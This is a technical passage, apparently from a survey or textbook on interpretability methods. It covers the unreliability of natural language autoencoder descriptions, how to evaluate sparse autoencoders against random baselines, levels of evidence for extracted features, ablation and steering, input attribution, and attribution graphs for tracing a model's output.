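Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split descriptions from four released NLAs into separate claims and checked each against the input text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Despite these errors, the descriptions contain plenty of information about the text. Another model that saw only the descriptions picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

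Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs tend to get the theme right but invent the specifics, such as the name of a king in a passage about Korean history. For their Opus 4.6 NLA, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Claims that recur at several nearby tokens are also more reliable.

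Zhang and Turner then asked how much the warm start matters. They trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another from deliberately false guesses:

| Starting guesses | Explained variance after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

An NLA can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well even when almost nothing it writes is true. One reason may be that even the false guesses usually included the correct last word of the text. An NLA that started only from the paragraphs about the last token reached 0.67.

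More training doesn't fix the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued, and Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased with explained variance in three open models.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee a truthful description. If the verbaliser swaps "French" and "German" everywhere and the reconstructor swaps them back, every score stays the same, but a reader gets the language wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) similarly argue in philosophical terms that a sentence can single out an activation and still misdescribe it.

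Denamganaï also tested this on two models. A judge read an NLA description and ranked a true account of the conversation against versions with one or two details changed. On a scale where 0% means no better than with shuffled descriptions and 100% means perfect, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When given the conversation itself instead of a description, the judge scored 92–100%. Matching a description to its conversation was much easier, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen.

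Some true information also does not raise the reconstruction reward. Lek and colleagues show that when all activations have length 1, the lowest expected error for a description is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose four equally likely activations point right, left, up and down. Their average is zero, so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half of them, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2. "Right or up" also rules out half, but the error falls to 0.59. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the description to help clean up a noisy copy of the activation, and "horizontal" does help with this task. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

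Another fix, tested in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), is to add a judge that rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, but using it only in a final phase of 50 steps made them substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere.

NLA descriptions can omit information that the activations contain. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could detect that a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer, and neither longer training nor their improvements helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information of this kind. But in two other models, Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation even though the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, so the information was present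 at least in those models.

Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check than claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to form hypotheses, then test them by other means. A probe is a natural choice once the NLA has suggested a property to look for.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What comes out | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
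| Linear probe | Activations labelled for a named property | Weights that read the property | One small fit per property | Can a linear map read this property here? |
| Difference of means | The same labelled activations | A direction | Two averages per property | How does the average activation shift when the property is present? |
| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled activations, a dictionary size and a sparsity level | Up to millions of latents without names | Hours for small models; the Gemma Scope collection took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute | Which directions rebuild the activations a few at a time? |
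| Transcoder | A layer's inputs and outputs, a dictionary size and a sparsity level | A sparse imitation of the layer | Training for every layer replaced | How could a few latents do this layer's computation? |
| Weight decomposition | The weights and a sample of inputs | Simple pieces of the weight matrices | Known only for models up to about 100 million parameters | Which parts of the weights does this input need? |
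| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and another model's starting guesses | A few paragraphs per activation | For Gemma-3-27B, 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips after the warm start; then about 500 tokens of text per activation | What might be in this activation that nobody thought to look for? |

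## Testing an extracted feature

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a latent that is active on French text. An analyst who concludes that the model has a feature for French could be making a weak claim, that the model's activations contain information about the language, or a much stronger one, that the model uses this latent's direction to write French. Even a perfect description of when the latent is active supports only the weaker claim.

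### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. For the French latent, these would be:

| Level | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Represented | The activations carry some information about the language | A decoder predicts the language of new texts better than a predictor that doesn't see the activations |
| 2. Accessible | A stated kind of decoder, such as a linear one, can read the language accurately | The decoder's R² on new texts is at least 1 − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε |
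| 3. Identified | The latent's direction is the network's own, up to sign and scale | The direction matches a known one, or at least reappears in independent training runs |
| 4. Able to stand in for the activation | The autoencoder's reconstruction can replace the activation | The model's outputs stay the same after the replacement |
| 5. Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Removing or altering the feature has the expected effect |
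| 6. Predictive | The account of the feature holds beyond the data behind it | The analyst correctly predicts the results of new interventions |

Passing a higher level doesn't guarantee passing the lower ones. A dictionary of wrong directions can reconstruct activations well enough to replace them, so it can pass level 4 and fail level 3.

### Reading the property

The code h = f₁ − f₂ passes at level 1 but fails at level 2 if the decoder has to be linear, because no linear map recovers more than half the variance of either feature.

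A probe's high score can also mislead, since the probe may score almost as well on an untrained network. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) describes linear probes for two properties of geometric constraint problems, tested on eight pretrained language models. The probes scored 0.68–0.72 for the first property and 0.72–0.74 for the second. Pretraining added 0.17–0.22 to the scores for the first property but at most 0.05 for the second, because probes for the second scored 0.68–0.69 even on untrained networks.

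Some properties are also easy to guess from the input. Shi and colleagues describe an attempt to reconstruct chess positions from the latents of an early layer. The reconstruction scored 0.52, although probes found little information about the board in that layer. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, and the score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left those squares out.

### Known features in synthetic data

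Level 3 is harder to test because nobody knows a real network's own directions in advance. One option is to build artificial activations from known features and check whether an autoencoder finds them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with random positive strengths. The autoencoders had ideal settings for these data, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the direction of some latent.

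When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs also recovered almost none. In a second test, some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, with frequencies ranging from about 6% of activations down to about 1 in 300,000. Explained variance was about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

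Wrong directions can reconstruct activations well because the autoencoder uses a different small set of them for each input. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures this effect in vectors that describe places on the Earth's surface. Picking 16 of 1,024 random directions for each place explained 78% of the variance in one dataset, compared with 70% for the best fixed set of 16 directions.

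Probing can also miss a dictionary's failure to identify the directions of features. Shi and colleagues report that, on another synthetic benchmark, single latents predicted the known features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine similarity between latents and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across dictionaries.

The features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment were independent of one another, which is unrealistic. TopK also did best on a benchmark with correlated features. But on language-model activations, versions of TopK with random parts did nearly as well as the trained one, so the team suspects that TopK's success is specific to synthetic data.

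### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual evaluations can detect learning on real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
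- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine when each latent responds stay random.

Everything else in each baseline was trainable. In the interpretability test, a language model described a latent from its top examples, then another copy used the description to guess which of 100 passages activated it. The trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and a baseline 0.87. The table gives the other results for BatchTopK with an average of 160 active latents:

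| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Predicting a concept from five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline comparison, the best baseline for each test scored 0.69 against the trained autoencoder's 0.72 for predicting a concept from one latent (sparse probing), and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The two baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every test. With three training runs per version, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

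The editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the first and preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor by that standard. In a later Gemma layer and a Llama-3-8B layer, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51–0.53, so the test could hardly show a difference there.

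The sparse probing result casts more doubt on the metric. These dictionaries had 73,728 latents, so for almost any concept, some latents will match it by chance, and the test picks the best match.

### Are autoencoders lazy?

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders may be in a lazy training regime, in which small adjustments to random directions produce most of the performance. They noticed that after 5% of its training, one JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, though most of its directions were still close to where they started. They tested this idea with the soft-frozen decoder. They calculated that the probability of an arbitrary feature direction lying within the allowed range of any latent is below 10^−315.

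That calculation rules out an exact match, but a direction can still move far towards a feature within the limit. For example, 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. "Lazy" may therefore be too strong a word for the soft-frozen decoder. Even with a stricter limit of 0.95, a direction can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. The team presents lazy training only as a hypothesis.

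There seems to be no detailed published rebuttal, but other experiments show limits to how far the result generalises. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues tested whether changing a few latents could make the model name a different recipient in a sentence. Shi and colleagues report that a frozen decoder did much worse than trained dictionaries on this test. In the second dataset of Earth embeddings, trained autoencoders left 8.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 47% for a frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

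### Untrained networks and perfect dictionaries

A different baseline randomises the network instead of the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that latents from random and trained transformers were similarly interpretable. The later conference version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports similar interpretability scores for the two in many settings, across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights.

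According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers think the result is valid, but that the automated method of describing latents explains part of it. An untrained transformer still passes on information about which token it received, and a latent that is active on a single token is easy to describe. Such latents would reflect the text rather than anything the model had learned.

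Testing features against known properties can distinguish trained from untrained networks. In the chess experiments, the best dictionaries for a trained model scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, while dictionaries for an untrained model scored 0.01. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98, so even the best dictionaries missed some of the model's information about the board.

A good metric should also give a high score to a perfect dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a "perfect oracle" that has the true directions and exact values of 4,096 synthetic features. According to Shi and colleagues, this oracle ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on a common metric of how well removing latents eliminates a spurious correlation. A higher score on that metric therefore can't be evidence of better features.

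### Training the autoencoder twice

If a latent's direction reflects the network rather than the autoencoder's random start, an autoencoder with a different start should find it too. Published rates of agreement vary widely. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched 91.8% of latents between dictionaries of 512 latents, but only 54.5% between dictionaries of 32,768. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used the same threshold but counted only unique matches, and found fewer than 4%. The stricter rule probably explains only part of the gap, since the models and dictionaries also differed.

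The average similarity between matched latents can be more informative than the number of matches above a threshold. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) paired each latent with one from another run on an image model and found average cosine similarities of 0.53 for ReLU autoencoders and 0.56 for TopK. Agreement between runs also means little if they start from the same initialisation. Shi and colleagues describe one design that appeared very stable because its deterministic initialisation made the dictionaries identical before training began.

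Unstable latents can still contain reproducible information. Suppose activations vary equally in every direction within a plane. One run might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No latent in one run has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any latent in the other, but both pairs span the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports this pattern in trained autoencoders. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but they lay in subspaces that reappeared across runs.

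Two latents with closely matching directions may still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore studies whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to its counterpart in another run.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often splits one broad latent into several narrow ones. The split doesn't show that the network makes the same distinctions, because the training objective can favour splitting even when the data contain no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues with data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two true features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

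Absorption, as in the red-triangle example, causes a different error, in which a general latent does not activate on some inputs that have its property. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that responded to words beginning with S, but not to "short", which had its own latent. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they took the probe direction for the letter S out of the "short" latent, removing that latent no longer had this effect. The "short" latent had therefore been carrying the first-letter information.

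This experiment also shows why top examples can't reveal absorption. Even if every word that activates the general latent begins with S, the description "words beginning with S" is still wrong about "short", which doesn't activate it. An analyst has to start from inputs with the property and check which ones fail to activate the latent.

A dictionary that is too small can make the opposite mistake and merge correlated features, because merging them lowers its reconstruction error. But the network may have merged them too, in which case the dictionary describes the network correctly.

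### What the reconstruction leaves out

To test level 4, the analyst replaces an activation with its reconstruction and measures how much the model's loss rises. Researchers often report the percentage of "loss recovered", which depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.2. If setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 12, the reconstruction has recovered 98% of the difference. If the baseline is instead the activation's average, which gives a loss of 4, the figure is 90%.

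The part of an activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild is its residual. In one fit for Gemma 2 9B that Shi and colleagues report, the unexplained share of the variance with n latents is about

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317).

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. According to the formula, no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6%, though this limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested.

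The residual contains more than noise. Its size is largely predictable from the activation, with an R² of 0.70–0.95, and larger dictionaries tend to fail on the same contexts as smaller ones. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residuals from a circuit built from latents severely disrupted the circuit.

Explained variance is also a poor guide to how much the part a dictionary misses matters. Gurnee and colleagues split activations for various concepts into a component made from a few J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this component between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. A dictionary could therefore explain over 90% of the variance and still miss most of what produces this behaviour.

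### Ablation, patching and steering

Level 5 requires an intervention. The three usual kinds support different conclusions:

| Intervention | What the analyst does | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets a feature to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input | The output depends on the feature on these inputs, given this replacement | Whether the replacement itself caused the damage |
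| Activation patching | Copies part of the activation from a run on another input | The copied part is enough to shift the output | Whether the part is necessary, or the only one that would work |
| Steering | Adds a multiple of a direction | The direction can control the behaviour at this strength | Whether the model normally uses it this way |

A failed ablation is not proof that the network ignores a feature, because another component may do the same job.

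A latent can match a known direction and still have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested two autoencoders on synthetic data with 22 well-represented features. In the good autoencoder, removing a matched latent typically changed the target feature about 169 times as much as everything else. In a deliberately degraded one, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present, so removing them did nothing. These latents still counted as having recovered their features because the usual measure compares only decoder directions.

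Random controls are as important for interventions as for interpretability scores. Shi and colleagues describe a classifier that had learned to predict people's professions from their gender, because the two coincided in its training data. Marks and colleagues had a person remove 55 latents that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while removing 55 random latents left it at 24.4%. This is good evidence that the choice of latents mattered.

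Counting the latents that have a causal effect is less informative. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted 328 such latents in a trained autoencoder and 3,040 after replacing its encoder with a random one. The random encoder activated nearly every latent, which is why far more of them affected the output.

### Edits outside the normal range

Editing a feature can produce an activation that the network never encounters in normal use. If a feature's value is always between 9 and 11, setting it to zero removes its variation but also gives later layers an input far outside the range they were trained on. Any damage may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from losing the feature. Using the average value, 10, reduces this problem, and using the value from another real input also preserves normal variation. But if the feature usually varies together with others,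 even a normal value can create an impossible combination.

Steering makes the problem worse because the analyst can choose any strength. Cassano and colleagues examined methods that use latents to erase concepts from image generators. At typical strengths, 45–100% of the edited activations, depending on the autoencoder, had lengths outside the normal range. Visible defects appeared in 43–61% of the resulting images, compared with 1–2% without edits. The latents had located the concepts correctly. When they were used only to find the affected patches, and those patches were replaced by other means, one method's defect rate fell from 57% to 16%.

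A steering test should cover a range of strengths and measure how much steering damages the model's output. In a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that scored fluency, instruction following and the presence of the intended concept, stronger steering always made models worse at following instructions. Steering with autoencoder latents scored 0.165 out of 2 overall, compared with 0.239 for differences of means and 0.894 for prompting. Results depend heavily on which latents are chosen. Another team chose them using labelled examples and got much better results, though these were still worse than prompting.

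### Matching claims to causal evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that many disputes about features come from evidence that answers a different question from the one in the conclusion. They use the three rungs of causal inference described by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with refusal of harmful requests as the example:

- **Association.** Activations predict whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that refusal is readable from the layer, but an earlier computation could be causing both.
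- **Intervention.** Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a causal effect on the tested prompts, but not the claim that the analyst has found the only refusal mechanism or that the edit will work on new attacks.
- **Counterfactual.** On a particular prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse.

Evidence on one rung can't by itself support a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method established. They judged the wording by verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use without causal meaning, so the study doesn't show that half the claims were wrong.

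Counterfactual claims about a network seem verifiable when the edit is precisely defined, though Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. An analyst can rerun the network on the same prompt, with the same random choices, and change one number, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both treatments at the same moment. Claims about concepts are harder to test, such as what the model would have done had it not recognised a request as harmful. Many different edits could correspond to "not recognising" it, and they may produce different results.

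### Whether the explanation is unique

A feature is identifiable if the available evidence allows only one answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order and scale of the latents. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee this. If an encoder r and a decoder q rebuild an activation h as q(r(h)), applying any invertible transformation after r and undoing it before q leaves the reconstruction unchanged but may change what every latent means. A sparsity penalty rules out many of these alternatives, but it can also favour the wrong one, as the red-triangle example shows.

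Mathematicians can prove that the extracted features are unique under extra assumptions. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the autoencoder provably recovers the concepts that change. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data, even with more computing power or a lower loss. For standard sparse autoencoders, Shi and colleagues cite an analysis in which the best solutions recover the true features only under very strict sparsity conditions.

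Researchers who favour a pragmatic approach would judge a method by whether it helps with a well-chosen task, not by whether its features are unique. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task carries over to another only if the evidence rules out explanations that work on the first but fail on the second. They accept that tasks have different requirements. A classifier works equally well after any invertible linear remixing of the features, so this ambiguity doesn't matter for building a detector, but editing one fact requires separating it from the rest.

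### Predicting new results

At level 6, the analyst must make a prediction that could be false. The weekday circle in Llama models passed level 5 but failed level 6. When researchers moved an activation partway between two days, the result did not match what they would expect if positions around the circle represented time, which is the natural interpretation.

Descriptions of latents do poorly on a similar test. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave a language model small groups of latents that were active on similar text and asked it to pick the one that would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.457 when shown the latents' top examples. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also shown the tokens each latent promotes and the latent's connections to later latents. The experiment covered only ten groups, but it suggests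 that knowing when a latent is active tells us little about what it will do.

### A test protocol

The steps below start with the tests that need the least compute. An analyst who only wants a detector can stop after step 2. The random baselines in step 4 need more compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 chip for each autoencoder, so three runs each of a trained autoencoder and three baselines would take about 144 hours.

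1. **State the claim.** Name the property, the layer, the data and the level of claim, and write down a result that would count against it.
2. **Read the property on new inputs.** Compare the decoder with one that sees only simple facts about the input, with the same decoder on an untrained copy of the network, and with a control task that uses random labels.
3. **Try the method on known features.** Use synthetic data with unequal frequencies and correlations, and report the share of features recovered as well as the explained variance.
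4. **Train the random baselines.** Give them the same data and settings as the real autoencoder. If a metric can't tell them apart, don't use it as evidence of learned features.
5. **Look for the latent again.** Retrain from independent random starts and compare both directions and subspaces. Then collect inputs that have the property and check for absorption by finding those on which the latent is silent.
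6. **Replace the activation with its reconstruction.** Measure the change in the model's outputs on the behaviour of interest, and test separately what the residual contributes.
7. **Intervene at several strengths.** Use replacement values from real inputs where possible. Include random directions of the same size, check that the edited activations stay in the normal range, and measure behaviours that should not change.
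8. **Predict new interventions.** Record the predictions before running the experiments, include prompts unlike those used so far, and compare the results with those of a simpler account.

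## Explaining a single output through features

Berner and colleagues suggest that understanding a network's features is linked to understanding the reasoning behind its results. To explain a single output this way, such as why a language model completed a sentence with "Austin", an analyst needs three premises:

- The network represents the features on this input. This is false if the extraction tool made them up, as a sparse autoencoder can do with a latent for "red triangle".
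- The network uses them on this input. A model may represent the language of every prompt, for example, without its answer to 36 + 59 depending on the language.
- Their combined effect accounts for the output. This fails if something missing from the list contributed a lot, or if the effects don't combine in the way the analyst assumes.

Most tests of extracted features average over many inputs. A feature can pass all of them without contributing to a particular output, so the analyst has to measure its contribution to each output separately.

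### Scoring parts of the input

Older explanation methods ignore internal features. They give each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its contribution to the output f(x). Three methods are standard:

1. A saliency map scores each part by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with that part.
2. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the actual input x. The score for part i is (xᵢ − bᵢ) times the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line.
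3. The Shapley value switches the parts from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. The score for part i is the change in output when it switches, averaged over every possible order.

With integrated gradients and Shapley values, the scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. The table compares the three methods when every baseline value is 0 and every actual value is 1.

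| Function | Gradient at the input | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| x₁x₂² | 1 and 2 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x − 2x² | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient gives both inputs of min(1, x₁ + x₂) a score of zero once the output has reached its maximum. The two complete methods give different scores for x₁x₂², and the function does not determine which scores are right.

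The last two functions show a more serious problem. Raising x slightly from 1 raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other, yet both complete methods give x a score of 1 in each case. With a single input, any complete method must give a score of f(1) − f(0), so none could distinguish these functions.

Bilodeau and colleagues published a general version of this result in 2024. It covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For a rich enough class of models, a complete and linear method isn't guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting whether a small change to one part of the input would raise or lower the output.

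The plain gradient answers that local question. But in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some popular refinements of saliency maps barely changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* compares these earlier debates with the later dispute over whether attention explains a transformer's outputs.

Input scores also don't show the steps between input and output. If a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", high scores for "Dallas" and "capital" would be equally consistent with the model working out the state first and with it having memorised the answer. To distinguish the two, an analyst has to attribute the output to internal features. The theorem still applies to these attributions, because it holds for functions of features as well as functions of pixels.

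### Splitting a logit

The simplest case is the last step of a language model, where a linear map turns the final activation h into logits. Suppose a dictionary rebuilds this activation from latents with values zᵢ and directions dᵢ, leaving a residual r:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r.

If u is the vector that reads off the logit of one token, then (leaving out any constant)

u·h = z₁(u·d₁) + z₂(u·d₂) + … + u·r.

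Each latent therefore contributes its value times a readout weight, u·dᵢ. Suppose two latents are active with values 2 and 1, their readout weights are 0.8 and −0.3, and the residual contributes 0.4. The logit is

2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.3) + 0.4 = 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.7.

The residual contributes 0.4 of the 1.7 logit, or about 24%, which the two latents don't explain. Such percentages can be misleading when contributions cancel. If the second readout weight were −1.8, the logit would be 0.2 and the same residual would be 200% of it, so it is safer to report the contributions themselves.

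A residual affects the output only through its component along u, so a tiny residual can matter much more than a large one.

A single logit also doesn't determine the model's choice, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A latent that adds 1.6 to both "Austin" and "Houston" doesn't explain why the model preferred "Austin". To explain that preference, the analyst should decompose the difference between the two logits, using u for "Austin" minus u for "Houston".

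A real transformer rescales the activation just before the final linear map, by a factor that depends on the whole activation. The split is exact only if the analyst holds this factor at its value for the current input. Removing a latent can change the factor, so the split doesn't exactly predict the effect of removing it.

### Where the contributions stop adding up

Earlier layers are nonlinear, so the effects of separate features there need not sum to their combined effect. Suppose the output is the larger of two feature values, max(z₁, z₂), and both values are 1. Removing either feature leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. An analyst who removes one feature at a time will conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the whole output.

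The opposite happens with min(z₁, z₂). Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the separate effects add up to 2 even though the output is only 1.

Shapley values would give each feature 1/2 in both cases, so the scores would at least sum to the output. But they would also give each feature 1/2 for the average (z₁ + z₂)/2, where removing one feature lowers the output to 1/2. The scores don't show whether one feature is enough, both are necessary, or each contributes half of the output. Someone who wants to change the output needs to know which is true.

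Removing features in groups can reveal the difference, but there are too many groups to try them all. With 100 active latents, there are 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ groups of any size.

Redundancy is common in language models. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found several parallel paths to the output in almost every prompt they investigated. When a model names Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one path leads from his name to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. But parallel paths aren't always interchangeable. In a smaller model, suppressing the latents for either "Michael Jordan" or "sport" had a large effect on the answer.

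### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces one output back through many layers of latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. **Train a substitute for the MLPs.** They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. **Build the replacement model.** This is the original model with the transcoder's outputs in place of the MLPs' outputs.
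3. **Correct it for one prompt.** At each layer and position, add an error node that supplies whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. On this prompt, the corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original.
4. **Draw the graph.** The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. Each edge is the value of the earlier node times a weight that is constant for this prompt. The edges into a latent add up to its input, before the threshold that decides whether it is active.
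5. **Prune it.** Keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. **Label and group the latents.** The team does this largely by hand, and combines latents that play the same role on this prompt into "supernodes".
7. **Test the graph on the original model.** Change some latents' contributions and check whether other latents and the output respond as the graph predicts.

In step 5, the team expresses each edge as a share of the total input to the node it enters, ignoring signs, and multiplies the shares along each path. Suppose a latent receives 3 from an earlier latent and 1 from an error node, and supplies half the input to the output logit. Along these paths, the earlier latent's influence is 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375, and the error node's is 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. A node's total influence is the sum over all its paths to the logit.

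Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87 and one with 55 nodes scored 0.70. (This score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from nodes other than errors, and it is unrelated to completeness in input attribution.)

### How far to trust a graph

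The exact match in step 3 is not evidence that the graph is right. Error nodes supply everything the transcoder misses, so even a useless transcoder would match the original model perfectly. Without error nodes, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model agreed with the original's top token on only 50% of prompts. This slightly understates the agreement, because the team left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

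A more useful check is to measure how much of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, which have no incoming edges and so can't be traced further. In one example graph, 61% of the influence came from the prompt's tokens and the other 39% came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the tokens.

Cross-layer transcoders also shorten the paths in graphs, to an average of 2.3 steps in one example compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders. But the original model may actually use the extra steps. For a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in the first layer. If the model does pass the information along such a chain, the shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents the mechanism.

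Interventions test this more directly. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents and compared the effects on other latents with the graphs' estimates of their influence. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good but imperfect guide. One layer after a change, the corrected replacement model and the original responded in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

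A graph doesn't solve the problem of redundancy either. It describes the computation on one prompt and includes only the latents that were active, so it doesn't show whether an inactive latent would become active if another were removed.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model works out the state first or has memorised the answer.

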